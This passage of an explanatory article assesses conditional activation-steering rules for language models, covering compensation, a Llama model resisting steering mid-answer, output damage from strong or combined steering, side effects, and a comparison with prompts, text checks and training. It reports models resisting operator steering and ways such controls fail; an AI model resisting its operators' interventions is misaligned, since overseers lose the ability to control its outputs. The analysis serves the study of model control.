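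If compensation is linear, designers can measure it and adjust the strength of a write to allow for it. But the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range, and strong steering often pushes the signal outside it. Both studies also removed or weakened signals, so their results apply more directly to rules that suppress a feature than to rules that add one.

A model can also recover from steering partway through an answer, as McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated SAE features. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and gave a much better explanation while the steering continued. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of answers,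 compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Telling it to get back on track if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%. Most useful steering conflicts less with the prompt, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a safety rule would meet such resistance. Resistance is still worth monitoring because a model may resist helpful steering in the same way as harmful steering.

Raising the steering strength to overcome resistance also harms the model's output. In AxBench, stronger steering always made models worse at following the instruction. Beyond some strength the text deteriorates, and the usual automatic checks can miss this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which checks for repeated words and very short answers detected no failures, although the variety of words had dropped to about a third of normal.

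They also found damage that appears only when several writes act together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and car repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless codes. Random directions that changed the hidden state by a similar amount did so in 6 of 2,400. Testing the three rules separately would not have revealed this failure, so rules that can fire together need testing together.

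The controls also affect the model's output on unrelated prompts. Zhang applied the multiple-choice controls to 32 questions they were not meant to affect and measured the change in next-token probabilities, using a divergence that is 0 for no change. The average divergences ranged from 0.110 to 0.582, well above the tolerance of 0.001. The software did not penalise side effects when it chose the controls, so there may be room for improvement. Once a rule has fired, however, its condition cannot limit the write's other effects.

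### Compared with prompts, text checks and training

Operators already have other ways to change what a model does.

| Approach | Precision | Cost | Editing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on activations | Acts only when its condition holds, but both the reading and the write can miss | Little computation per token, plus data and testing for each concept | Quick for a condition, slower for a new concept or vector | Hidden states while the model runs |
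| Prompt | Good for topic and style, but the model may not follow it | A few extra tokens per request | Rewrite a sentence | Text only |
| Check on the text | Can judge what the model has written, but misses what it leaves out | From almost nothing for a word list to a second model's run | Change the list or the instructions | Text only |
| Further training | Can change behaviour broadly, but is hard to confine | High at first, then little or nothing per request | Train again | Weights, or a provider's training service |

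Prompting is so far the best method for making a model write about a chosen concept. Its average AxBench score rose from 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on the larger Gemma 2 9B, while the score of the best steering method, ReFT-r1, fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that models learn to follow prompts during training, which gives prompting an advantage over added vectors.

AxBench does not test conditional control, though. Its methods apply the concept to every answer, whereas a rule is appealing because it acts only when its condition is met. A prompt can also state a condition, but the model's own processing then determines whether it applies, and no log records the result. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, CAST usually kept a model to one subject better than a prompt did. An operator who wants the same change in every answer gains little from a rule, and a prompt or further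 training is the more natural choice.

Checks on text have the simplest requirements and work even when the operator cannot access the model's internals. None of the four approaches is reliable on its own against people who try to defeat it.

A rule can also read the hidden state without writing to it. If the rule simply stops the model, its success doesn't depend on a vector's effect or on later layers. In the example at the start, only detection and the choice of action would have to succeed, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases instead of 72.7% or less. *Detection Without Correction* recommends this kind of pairing, in which the system abstains or looks up the facts when an answer is flagged. The rule could instead insert a sentence into the model's reasoning, which redirected Okcu and colleagues' agent far more often than any edit to its activations. The sentence would also stay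 in the transcript for a reviewer to read.
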